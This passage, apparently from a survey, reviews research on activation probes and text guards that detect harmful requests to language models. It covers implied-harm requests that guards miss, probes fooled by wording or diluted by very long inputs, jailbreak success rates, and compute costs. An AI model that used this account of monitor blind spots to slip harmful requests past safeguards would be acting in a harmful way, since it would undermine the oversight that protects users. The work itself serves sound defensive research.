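On a separate set of 1,048 prompts, Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. A direct measure of the model's tendency to refuse scored 0.45. The version of Latent Guard that caught the most was therefore mainly a sensitive detector of refusal, so it can't be expected to catch a request that the model is fully willing to answer.

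The gain may also be smaller than it looks. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained certain phrases. A check of 135 replies to harmful prompts that had been counted as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help, so many of the "answered" requests that the filter caught had probably been refused in other words. This is less of a problem for Karne's labels, because a language model judged each reply and people checked a sample.

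Mishra and colleagues conclude that Karne's explanation fits filters that use activations from the end of the request, but that filters that use activations from just before the reply fail because they copy the model's decision about whether to answer. This suggests that a probe's position matters for indirect requests. A probe just before the reply could let a harmful request through because the model is about to answer it, even if the model has worked out what the request describes.

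Small classifiers on activations can also monitor the reply as the model writes it. *AERIC* (2026) trained three of them, with 387 parameters in total, mainly on explicit harm, and tested them on conversations where the harm depends on context. Their AUROC was 0.714 on one test set and 0.858 on another, compared with 0.683 and 0.822 for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard. The margins are small and the confidence intervals overlap, but in this case the activation filters did no worse than a text guard on implicit harm.

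### Harm that depends on the purpose

In Karne's requests, the wording of the harmful act itself could change. In a later experiment, reported in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) kept the act and the objects the same and changed only the reason given. They used five simulated kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove, and added 51 harmful reasons, each implied, stated as a fact or announced bluntly. For comparison, they also added a harmless reason of similar length.

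Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard flagged 92% to 98% of the blunt instructions but only 0% to 6% of those that implied the harm. The implied instructions weren't simply too vague, because people recognised a harmful intention in 82% of them and mistakenly saw one in only 10% of the harmless instructions. One of the two robot models completed the task about 95% of the time, whatever the reason for it.

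The thresholds came from chatbot conversations, which might have put the guards at a disadvantage, so Karne and Balaji reset them using 71 harmless robot instructions. When the new thresholds flagged one or two of the 71, the robot still completed the task without a flag in 50% to 90% of runs where the harmful reason was implied. When they flagged seven, or about 10%, the range was 13% to 62%.

In the language models that the robot models were built from, a linear probe separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly, even when the harm was only implied. After robot training, the probe's AUROC for implied harm fell by 0.20 in one family of models and 0.27 in the other. Further training for another purpose can weaken a probe because the probe depends on information the protected model retains. Such training doesn't affect a separate text guard.

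But the near-perfect scores before robot training may not reflect much understanding. A classifier that only counts words had an AUROC of 0.97 on the implied cases, because the harmful and harmless reasons used different vocabulary. It did better than any of the three guards, flagging 57% of the implied instructions and none of the harmless ones, but it had the advantage of being trained on instructions from the same experiment.

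Recognising the harm sometimes takes professional knowledge. *MENTOR* (Shan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) defines implicit domain risks as cases where a question doesn't state the harm, and the reader has to infer it from cues such as professional duties, the people involved or the likely consequences. In the paper's example, a general rule about fair competition may fail to flag a question that describes price-fixing in neutral business terms. This is close to indirect reference, because the question describes a forbidden practice without its usual name, and recognising it takes some knowledge of business law.

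The study's 3,000 questions cover education, finance and management, and domain experts checked each one. Fourteen language models, all from 2025 or earlier, gave unsafe answers to an average of 57.8% of the test questions, with a range from 20.8% to 88.5%. The scoring was strict, since any answer rated below 5 out of 5 for safety counted as unsafe. The study did not test separate filters.

Shan and colleagues then built a system that looks up relevant professional rules before the model answers, and has the model revise any answer that an automatic evaluator flags as unsafe. The average share of unsafe answers fell to 4.4%. Much of the improvement came from the rules. With GPT-4o, 3.8% of answers were unsafe under the full system, compared with 30.6% when the model could revise its answers but the system had no rules to look up. A text guard could also be given such rules, but an ordinary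 linear probe can't take text as input.

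## Whether probes respond to intent, topic or wording

A probe can catch a described hazard by responding to the topic rather than to harmful intent. A probe that responds to poisons as a topic will flag a harmful request that never names the poison, but it will also block a toxicologist who asks how to treat a patient. A school that wants to stop pupils from having their essays written for them has a milder version of this problem, because a probe that responds to essays as a topic would also block a teacher who wants help marking them.

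| | Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Plato named | "Write my essay on Plato." | "Write a marking guide for essays on Plato." |
| Plato described | "Write my essay on the author of *The Republic*." | "Write a marking guide for essays on the author of *The Republic*." |

A probe that responds to the topic flags all four requests, and one that responds to Plato's name flags only the top row. The school wants a probe that responds to intent, meaning what the request asks for and for what purpose, which flags the left column. A probe that responds to the phrase "Write my essay" also flags the left column, but it would flag "Write my essay on Kant" as well, which the school allows.

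Nobody seems to have tested probes on all four kinds of request. But researchers have replaced the subject of harmful requests while keeping the sentence pattern, and compared harmful and harmless requests on the same topic.

### Harmless subjects in harmful sentences

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate public collections of harmful prompts from ordinary instructions. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of new prompts from the same collections. But probes for seven models caught between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two other collections. Three further studies investigated the cause.

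In the first, Wang and colleagues compared the probes with a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the text. For each word or short run of words in a prompt, it adds

log( P(word | harmful) / P(word | harmless) )

to the prompt's score. The two probabilities reflect how often the word occurs in each kind of training prompt. On new prompts from the same collections, this simple method was right 84% to 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%. That doesn't prove that the probes relied on vocabulary too, but it shows that these tests were too easy to tell.

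In the second study, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless and kept the grammar and length the same. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes' accuracy fell from at least 98.6% on the original prompts to between 8% and 37% on the changed ones, so they wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless prompts.

For the third study, GPT-4o reworded the changed prompts so that they kept their harmless meaning but lost the original sentence pattern. The table shows accuracy on prompts from AdvBench, a collection of blunt harmful instructions:

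| Model | Original | Subject replaced | Subject replaced, sentence reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes mostly classified the same harmless content as harmless once the sentence pattern was gone, but the pattern may not be the only reason. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, which must have produced some odd requests. Rewording could have made them less odd as well as changing the pattern.

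Replacing a name with a description usually doesn't change the rest of the sentence, so these probes might well flag "Write my essay on the author of *The Republic*". They would probably also flag an essay request about anything else. High recall on described hazards is therefore weak evidence that a probe has recognised them, unless the experiment also includes harmless requests with the same sentence patterns.

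Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, because other types of classifier failed on the changed prompts in the same way. But those classifiers all learned from similar data, in which the sentence pattern predicted the label well, so their failure is just as consistent with poor training data.

### Prompts that only sound dangerous

Wang and colleagues also tested their probes on the harmless prompts in XSTest, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts for finding chatbots that refuse too much. Its 250 harmless prompts contain alarming words, as in the question about how to kill a Python process. They cover ten types, including figures of speech, definitions and historical events. The other 200 prompts are harmful and use the same alarming words, so those words alone don't show whether a prompt is harmful.

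OR-Bench is a larger collection with a similar purpose. Its hard subset contains 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but were classified as safe by the benchmark's moderation process, and another subset contains 655 toxic prompts. Unlike XSTest, the two subsets don't pair safe prompts with toxic ones that share their alarming words.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* used both sets. It trained probes on XSTest and held out some types of prompt for testing. On those types, the probes for four models had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text. Activations therefore had a clear advantage on prompts whose alarming words don't reveal the label.

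The probes' advantage was smaller and much less consistent on OR-Bench, where they scored 0.67 to 0.84, depending on the model, and the text classifier scored 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The false-positive rate of 29% to 42% mentioned earlier comes from the hard subset, which contains the study's closest match to the toxicologist's questions.

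Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, because the probes gave the toxic prompts lower scores. The study mainly tested whether a developer can reuse a probe on a later version of a model. The probes' AUROC hardly changed on later versions, but on versions retrained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

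### Harmful and harmless requests on one topic

XSTest pairs prompts that share alarming words, but the topics within a pair can be unrelated, as with killing a process and killing a person. A toxicologist's question may be on exactly the same topic as a harmful request, which makes the two harder to separate.

Schwarz (2026) tested this in *The Entanglement Wall* with 450 matched pairs of requests, which language models drafted and Schwarz reviewed and labelled. The requests in each pair share a specific topic and a similar form, but one asks for something that would enable harm and the other for legitimate work such as analysis, moderation or authorised defence. In the school's case, a pair would be one row of the table of essay requests.

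The main probes used the difference between the averages for 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 ordinary instructions. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 AdvBench prompts, then applied the probes unchanged to the main set of 70 pairs. The broad test in the table compares AdvBench with the harmless part of XSTest.

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless partners flagged |
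|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94% | 69% |

With these thresholds, a probe would catch nearly every harmful request on a sensitive topic, but it would also block most of the people who work on that topic. The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so a developer who tested only on XSTest would have concluded that false alarms were not a problem.

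The probes weren't responding to topic alone, since the harmful request scored higher than the harmless one on the same topic in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a probe can rank every pair correctly and still have no single threshold that separates harmful requests from harmless ones across topics. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 7 on one topic, and 5 and 3 on a milder topic. A threshold low enough to flag the harmful request at 5 also flags the harmless one at 7. The AUROC is 3/4, because the harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons.

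Schwarz also compared each harmful request with harmless requests from the same broad category, instead of with its partner on the same topic. The harmful request then scored higher only 71% to 88% of the time. For four of the five models, this drop was larger than chance would explain. So the specific topic seems to affect the score, and comparing two requests on the same topic removes some of that effect. A filter can't make that comparison because it receives one request at a time.

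A better threshold would help, but only partly. Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, using the balanced error:

balanced error = ½ · (share of harmful requests missed + share of harmless requests flagged)

Guessing gives 0.5. With the new thresholds, the probes scored 0.23 to 0.33.

Three other types of probe, trained on the same 200 prompts, had the opposite problem. They flagged at most 21% of the harmless partners but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests, partly because of their thresholds. With thresholds reset on the pairs, the best of the three types, a logistic regression, had a balanced error below 0.19 for four models but 0.30 for Llama.

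Two text classifiers trained on the same data did worse. The one using words scored 0.976 on the broad test but only 0.535 on the matched pairs, and the one using short sequences of characters scored 0.987 and 0.567. Both matched-pair scores are close to guessing. Activations therefore provided a real advantage over vocabulary, but not enough for a usable filter.

The pairs are synthetic, and only one person labelled them. An automated judge agreed with 94% of the labels, and dropping the pairs where it disagreed changed the AUROC by at most 0.023. But it rated the two requests in a pair as similar in form in only 72% of its checks, so some pairs differ in more than what they ask for. Other developers had also modified two of the five models to refuse less.

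### What activations contain and what training teaches a probe

These failures could mean that the activations don't distinguish a harmful request from legitimate work on the same topic, or that they do but the probes never learned the distinction. To find out which, Schwarz trained new probes on the matched pairs and tested them on held-out pairs. For three models, the new probes had an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 and a balanced error of 0.04 to 0.11. Probes trained on the main set also scored 0.93 to 0.98 on two other sets of pairs.

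AdvBench prompts differ from ordinary instructions in topic, tone and purpose, so a probe trained to tell them apart isn't penalized for relying on topic. Matched pairs, which share a topic but differ in intent, do penalize this, because a probe that responds only to topic gets one prompt in each pair wrong.

However, text classifiers improved almost as much. With matched training data, the two word-based classifiers reached about 0.95, and a classifier that used a small language model's summary of the text reached 0.91. In a separate test, adding activation-based predictions to those of a text classifier did not improve the results. Better training data therefore removed nearly all of the large advantage that activations had when the data was poor.

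Schwarz takes the success of the word-based classifiers as a sign that the pairs still contain telltale wording. The new probes may have used some of it too, so their scores show that a probe can learn to separate these pairs but don't prove that it learned to recognise intent.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether prompts were harmful. Three models correctly judged 96.5% to 100% of prompts in four collections, including harmful collections on which the probes had failed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. This is plausible, but they didn't report how the models judged the prompts with harmless subjects in harmful sentences. A model also does more computation when asked for a verdict, so the activations at the end of an ordinary request may not contain that verdict yet.

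Collecting matched pairs for every sensitive topic would be a lot of work, so it would help if probes could learn from broader data. Schwarz tried probes trained on 3,008 reviewed requests from 43 harmful and harmless categories, none of them from the test pairs. These probes also corrected for the way activations normally vary together. On the main set, they caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless partners. On the other three sets, they flagged only 5% to 14% of the harmless partners but caught as few as 56% of the harmful requests. This is a big improvement on blocking nearly everybody, but a service with many legitimate researchers still couldn't use these probes to refuse requests. Schwarz changed the data, the method and the prompt format together, so it isn't clear which change helped most.

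### More precise labels

Developers can also label their training data more finely. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at the company Reflection AI set out to tell attacks on computer systems from legitimate security work, which often involves the same tools and vocabulary. They started from a list of techniques, each with its own boundary between harmful and harmless. Purely defensive work, such as writing patches, always counts as harmless. Dual-use work, such as scanning a network, counts as harmful only when the purpose is malicious, and purely offensive work always counts as harmful.

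They then divided each conversation into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language model labelled the passages by answering a fixed set of policy questions. A refusal that follows a harmful request therefore gets a harmless label, so training pushes a probe to distinguish the two even though they share a topic. A single label for the whole conversation would mark the refusal as harmful too.

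The probe was trained on over a million labelled passages and carries information forward from earlier messages. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of difficult harmless conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. This suggests that careful labelling can make a probe useful in a field with many dual-use requests. The comparison probably favours the probe, though, because its training labels came from the same process as the test labels. That process also left unclear passages unlabelled, so the figures may leave out some of the hardest cases. A filter that refuses requests would also need a limit much lower than 5%.

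He, Sel and colleagues (2026) observed in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that probes kept flagging harmless expert discussions of biology even after training on plenty of harmless text from such fields. They attributed much of this to how the probes combine token scores. A probe that scores every token usually gives the highest scores most of the weight, so a few technical terms can determine whether it flags a long conversation.

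Their alternative averages the scores within each run of 16 tokens, then averages the K highest of those results:

z = (1/K) · (sum of the K highest window scores), with K = 8

Suppose one window in a harmless text scores 8 and the rest score 0. The highest score is 8, but z is only 1. A harmful text with eight windows that each score 4 has a lower peak but a higher z, 4. In practice the windows overlap, so a single very strong token can raise all eight scores, and the protection against such tokens is weaker than in this example. During training, the method also penalises uneven scores within harmless conversations.

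At a 1% false-positive rate, the method raised recall by about 36% relative to strong earlier probes of the same kind. It should help when an expert's text contains a few alarming terms. It seems less likely to help when the whole conversation concerns a sensitive topic, because many windows would score high. It could also reduce recall somewhat when the only evidence of a described hazard is one short phrase, but the experiments didn't test that.

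### Typing errors and an added instruction

Wording can also affect a probe when topic and intent stay the same. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, added about three ordinary typing errors to each message. At a 1% false-positive rate, the recall of a linear probe at the end of the message fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so reporting AUROC alone would have hidden most of the drop in recall. In a separate check on three models, which included tests with many more errors, an automated judge found that the models still understood what the user wanted in 94.6% of cases.

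The misspelt token's activations changed sharply, but the effect faded within about ten tokens. Probes that combined activations from the whole message therefore lost at most half a percentage point of recall. When errors were spread throughout the message, the better designs lost about 4 points, and one that gave every token equal weight lost 17 points. Combining activations from many tokens helps only if the probe can give less weight to the affected ones.

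David and colleagues also found a fix for probes that use a single position. They added a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens after the user's message and trained the probe on the activations at the end of the suffix. The system then discards the suffix so that it doesn't affect the reply. With this change, recall was 99.3% without typing errors and 98.7% with them. Training the original probe on messages with errors brought recall only to 93.8%.

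Unfamiliar data hurt the probes' performance more than typing errors did. When David and colleagues tested probes on datasets they had left out of training, the average AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the design, even without typing errors. On the left-out datasets that contained both harmful and harmless messages, the single-position probe caught only 39% of the harmful ones at a 1% false-positive rate, or 47% with the suffix.

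David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, then tested what the suffix should contain. One version told the model to label the message "malicious" or "benign". Another told it to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B", and others contained an irrelevant fact or an instruction to read carefully. The probe used the model's activations at the end of the suffix, so the model never produced a label. This resembles Wang and colleagues' method, except that they had the model give its verdict.

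Researchers tested probes on nine datasets with malicious prompts, each time leaving the tested dataset out of training. Adding a suffix that asked whether the prompt was malicious or benign raised the average AUROC by 0.038 for Llama and 0.032 for Gemma. Replacing those categories with meaningless labels still raised it by 0.036 and 0.027. For Qwen, which already scored highly, the gains were about 0.01. On Llama, adding an irrelevant fact or an instruction to read carefully made no clear difference. The request to classify therefore mattered more for ranking prompts than the categories it named.

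The categories mattered more at a strict threshold. The table gives average recall at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Suffix | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 30% | 18% |
| "A" or "B" | 22% | 34% | 35% |
| "Malicious" or "benign" | 51% | 35% | 42% |

These are large improvements for a small change, at least for Llama and Gemma, but the probes still missed about half or more of the malicious prompts. David and Fomin don't claim that the suffix makes a probe detect real harmfulness. They compared all the malicious prompts with one shared pool of harmless ones, which they didn't match by topic, so a probe could do better on their test and still block the toxicologist. Testing the suffix on Schwarz's pairs would show whether it helps with that problem.

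### Facts that are not in the request

Suppose a teacher and a pupil both type "Write a sample essay on Plato for my class to discuss." The teacher means it, but the pupil plans to hand the essay in. If the rest of the conversation is the same, the model computes the same activations for both, so any fixed probe gives them the same score. A text filter can't separate them either, because its input is the same too. If 95 of every 100 people who send this request are teachers, a filter that flags the request blocks 95 teachers by mistake, and one that allows it helps five pupils cheat. More training can't bring the mistakes below five per 100, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two groups.

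Schwarz writes the right verdict as H = h(T, I, C), where T is the text, I is the user's intent and C is the context, including the user's role and whether they have permission for what they are doing. A user can state these things in the request, but a filter can't check whether they are true, since someone who isn't a toxicologist can just as easily type "I am a toxicologist". The labels on the matched pairs therefore reflect what is stated in each request, and a probe that classified every pair correctly would still be wrong about people who lie.

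Information from outside the conversation can help. Schwarz suggests verified evidence of a user's role and permissions, along with human review and limits on how many requests a user can send. The school could give teachers their own accounts. For pupils' accounts, where few people need a marking guide, it might then use a probe that responds to Plato as a topic, and apply a looser threshold to teachers' accounts.

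## Accuracy and computing cost measured on the same data

A probe's clearest advantage over a text guard is that it adds almost no computation, provided that it can reuse the chatbot's activations. Several studies have run text monitors and probes on the same conversations to find out how much accuracy is lost by using a probe instead. None of them separated requests that name a hazard from requests that describe one, so their results apply to indirect requests only as far as those resemble the requests tested.

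### Guards and probes on the same replies

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared two text guards with four probes on 918 replies that Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, gave to two well-known types of jailbreak prompt. Of the replies, 384 were harmful. Each guard and probe judged the request together with the finished reply.

One guard was the 4-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which they used as released. The other was a general model with 7 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on 20,000 labelled exchanges from the same source as the probes' training data. The probes differ in how they combine tokens. Three use the average activations, the last token, or learned weights for each token. The fourth, the rolling probe, averages the scores in every run of 16 tokens and takes the highest average:

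score = max over i of (1/16) · Σ (w · x_t + b), for t from i to i + 15

The recall and false-positive columns below use thresholds that were supposed to flag 5% of safe replies. An operation is one addition or multiplication.

| Filter | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Added operations per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probe | 0.982 | 98.6% | 19.0% | 2.3 million |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 95.4% | 10.4% | 10,000 |
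| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 96.2% | 12.2% | 4.5 million |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 96.8% | 14.5% | 9.1 million |
| Fine-tuned guard, 7 billion | 0.995 | 98.3% | 6.2% | 7.0 trillion |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 0.996 | 96.8% | 5.6% | 3.4 trillion |

The best guard, with an AUROC of 0.996, ranks a safe reply above a harmful one in about 4 of 1,000 random pairs. The best probe, with an AUROC of 0.982, does so in about 18.

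For an exchange of L tokens with H activations per token, the rolling probe needs about 2LH + 2L operations, and a text guard with P parameters needs about 2PL. With L = 442 and H = 5,120, these formulas give 4.5 million operations for the probe. For Qwen3Guard, with P = 4 billion and a slightly shorter average input, they give 3.4 trillion, about 760,000 times as many.

This ratio overstates the saving because it leaves out the chatbot. By the same formula, Qwen2.5-32B needs about 28 trillion operations to process the exchange. The guard adds about 12% to that, so replacing it with the probe would save roughly a tenth of the total computing. The saving would be much larger if the guard were as big as the chatbot.

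### Why the false-positive rates drifted

On average, the probes flagged 19% of safe replies, although their thresholds were meant to flag 5%. Guan and colleagues had only 51 safe replies to set thresholds on. Each reply is about 2% of the total, so a threshold can flag two (3.9%) or three (5.9%) but not exactly 5%, and the threshold's position depends heavily on the few highest-scoring replies.

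Chance alone probably doesn't explain a drift to 19%. If the 51 replies were independent, a drift that large would happen less than 1% of the time. But replies to the same request stayed together when the data was split, so the 51 were probably less varied than independent replies would be. The two guards used the same 51 replies and stayed close to 5%, so probe scores might vary more than guard scores from one group of requests to another, but a single split isn't enough to tell.

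The average probe caught slightly more harmful replies than Qwen3Guard, but its false-positive rate was more than three times as high. Recall figures from this study therefore need to be read together with the actual false-positive rates.

### Alarms partway through a reply

A filter that checks the reply as the model writes it can stop a harmful answer early, but every check is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a safe reply gets 100 checks, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. Then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of safe replies would trigger at least one. The real figure is lower because successive checks read much of the same text, but a threshold that suits finished replies would still flag too many safe ones.

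Guan and colleagues rescored each reply every 32 characters. They set the threshold using the highest score each safe reply reached.

| Filter | Harmful replies caught | Median position of first alarm | Safe replies with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probe | 90.8% | 29% of the way through | 8.1% |
| Last-token probe | 61.8% | 26% | 14.5% |
| Rolling probe | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 82.4% | 15% | 4.7% |
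| Fine-tuned guard | 57.5% | 16% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 94.8% | 3% | 5.8% |

The two guards were almost equal on finished replies, but the fine-tuned one did badly on unfinished ones, probably because it was trained only on complete exchanges. The rolling probe came close to Qwen3Guard's recall and raised fewer false alarms, three compared with ten on 172 safe replies, but these counts are too small to be confident of the advantage. The study didn't record where the harmful material began in each reply, so even an early alarm may have come too late.

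Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and may work out what a request describes as they do so. In a smaller experiment with 1,250 replies from a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, Guan and colleagues tried to predict whether each reply would be harmful. Guards that received only the request did about as well as chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.51. The rolling probe, which used activations from the reasoning, reached 0.70. Guards that received the reasoning as text reached 0.67 and 0.65, and ranked different replies to the same request better than the probe did. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from access to the reasoning, whether as text or as activations.

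### When the activations aren't already there

For the reasoning experiment, Guan and colleagues fed the reasoning model's text through Qwen2.5-32B and probed Qwen's activations instead of the reasoning model's own. This requires a full pass through a 32-billion-parameter model, which takes about eight times as much computing as running a 4-billion-parameter guard.

Such replays were also less accurate. On finished replies from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rolling probe had an AUROC of 0.962, compared with 0.978 for Qwen3Guard. On replies from the reasoning model, the AUROC was 0.887 for the probe, 0.916 for Qwen3Guard and 0.955 for the fine-tuned guard.

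A replayed probe can still be useful. Guan and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model safety training, then trained it further on harmless data, which raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 5.8% to 50.0%. Blocking the replies that the rolling probe flagged lowered the success rate to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. When the researchers tested all three filters on a smaller model, the text guards also blocked jailbreaks, and Qwen3Guard let slightly fewer attacks through than the probe, with fewer false alarms.

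Probe timings also depend on reuse. Llorente-Saguer found that guards with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds per request on one graphics card. A probe took 26 milliseconds when it needed its own pass through a model and 4 milliseconds when it shared an existing pass. Alfano and colleagues tested a probe with about 350,000 parameters on a running service with 64 simultaneous users and found that it reduced the amount of text the service produced by 0.6%. That figure doesn't account for the additional graphics processor the probe ran on.

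A school that rents its chatbot from another company usually receives only text, so it can't attach a probe. It would have to use a text filter, rely on the company's own filters, or pay to replay every conversation through an open model.

### Retraining only the last layer

As a compromise between a probe and a separate guard, a developer can copy the chatbot's last layer and retrain only the copy to classify requests. Each request goes through the shared layers once, then the original last layer continues with the answer and the copy outputs the classification.

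*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared this design with probes and with four separate guards of different sizes. All of them judged only the request. The training set had about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The test included about 2,500 prompts that had drawn harmful replies from another Claude model. The team compared the filters by the area under the recall curve, using only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale, so that performance at unusably high rates didn't affect the result.

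The retrained layer performed about as well as a guard that uses 25% as much computing as the chatbot. The team gives 4.25% as an illustrative figure for the layer, because Anthropic keeps the real figures confidential. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement. The performance of the two best probes fell between that of guards that use 2% and 9%. One of these probes uses about 0.1%, while the other adds a short instruction to the request and uses about 3%. A probe that averaged over the whole request performed worse than the smallest guard, which uses 0.6%.

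The retrained layer matched separate guards on unfamiliar prompts, although it did noticeably worse than them on prompts like those in its training data. Cunningham and colleagues attribute its performance on unfamiliar prompts to the larger model underneath it. That fits the argument that a filter built on the protected model can use facts a small guard never learned, but they didn't test obscure descriptions.

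McKenzie and colleagues found a similar ranking when they tested high-stakes conversations. Probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 beat monitors with 1 billion parameters and a fine-tuned one with 12 billion. A fine-tuned monitor with 8 billion parameters and larger prompted models did better than the probes, but added up to a million times as much computation. So a probe generally performs like a small or medium-sized monitor. The Reflection AI probe that beat a large text monitor on cyberattacks is an exception, but it was trained on over a million labelled passages.

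McKenzie and colleagues also found a false alarm similar to the earlier results on wording. Someone asked whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through an emergency exit, and the probe rated the question high-stakes. It no longer did so when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

### Nine test sets for Gemini

In the most detailed comparison, Kramár and colleagues at Google built probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with Gemini models prompted to classify the text of the same requests. Eight alternative prompts worked no better, so poor wording probably didn't limit the prompted models' performance.

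A filter that works on short, plain requests can fail on other kinds, so they used nine test sets. Four contain harmless material:

- ordinary short requests about coding
- short questions about computer security, such as how a famous breach happened
- conversations about security that run over several messages
- ordinary coding requests with whole software projects attached, which average more than 900,000 tokens

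The other five sets contain attacks. These include short requests, conversations that gradually become malicious, and harmful requests placed inside very long code. The last two sets combine harmful requests with published jailbreaks or embed them in narratives that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. For the narratives, an automated judge checked that the model's reply was still harmful, because rewriting a request can accidentally make it harmless.

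To compare filters by a single number, Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates e₁ to e₉:

combined error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight w is 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on security questions. Flagging one more ordinary request in a hundred therefore counts as much as missing ten more attacks in a hundred. The stated reason is that real attacks are rare. Each probe's threshold is the one that minimises the combined error on separate short requests.

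The choice of weights has a large effect. When missed attacks had a weight of 1, the first value tried, the probe that was eventually selected flagged only 0.2% of ordinary short requests instead of 0.7%, but it missed 70% of the narrative attacks instead of 42%.

### Finding a short attack in a very long request

The probe that averages its scores over all the tokens missed 99% of the attacks in very long requests. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token scores −1. In a request of 200 tokens, the average is 4.5. In a request of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the attack.

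An attention probe gives more weight to relevant tokens, but its weights must add up to 1. If each of the 100 attack tokens gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they get 99% of the total weight in the short request but only about 1% in the long one. The attention probe missed 88% of these attacks.

Taking a maximum avoids this, because ordinary tokens can't pull a maximum down. The MultiMax design first passes each token's activations through a small neural network to get y_j. It then has several "heads", each with its own list of weights v_h, and adds up their highest scores:

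f = Σ_h max over j of (v_h · y_j)

The 100 attack tokens now produce the same maximum at any length. But a long request has more harmless tokens, and any one of them might score high by accident. A version with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless requests.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a maximum over short windows instead. For the ten tokens that end at position t,

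window score = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j

where v_j is the score of token j and α_j is its attention weight. The probe uses the highest window score. One odd token now usually has less influence, because it shares its window with nine others, and text outside the window can't dilute an attack inside it. This probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless requests.

The Anthropic study had used another remedy, a running average in which each new token counts for half:

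A_t = ½ · s_t + ½ · A_(t−1)

Here s_t is the token's score, and the final score is the highest value A reaches. After a run of zeros, one token with a score of 1 raises A to 0.5, and three in a row raise it to 0.875. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, this design missed 1.7% of long attacks, but it flagged 14% of long harmless requests and 75% of harmless security conversations.

A developer could also train an attention probe directly on long requests, whereas the windowed probe trained only on shorter ones. This worked about as well as the windowed probe, with 1.3% of long attacks missed, but training took 22 times as much computing because the activations take up too much memory. At 5,000 numbers per token and two bytes per number, for example, a single request of a million tokens produces 10 gigabytes of activations from one layer.

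Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to search through about 2,500 probe designs. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The search also led to designs that use maxima, and its best design performed about as well as the windowed probe.

### Error rates on each set

The table gives false-positive rates for the four harmless sets and the share of attacks missed for the other five. "Windowed" is the selected probe.

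| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average probe | Attention probe | Windowed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary, short | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless: security, short | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% |
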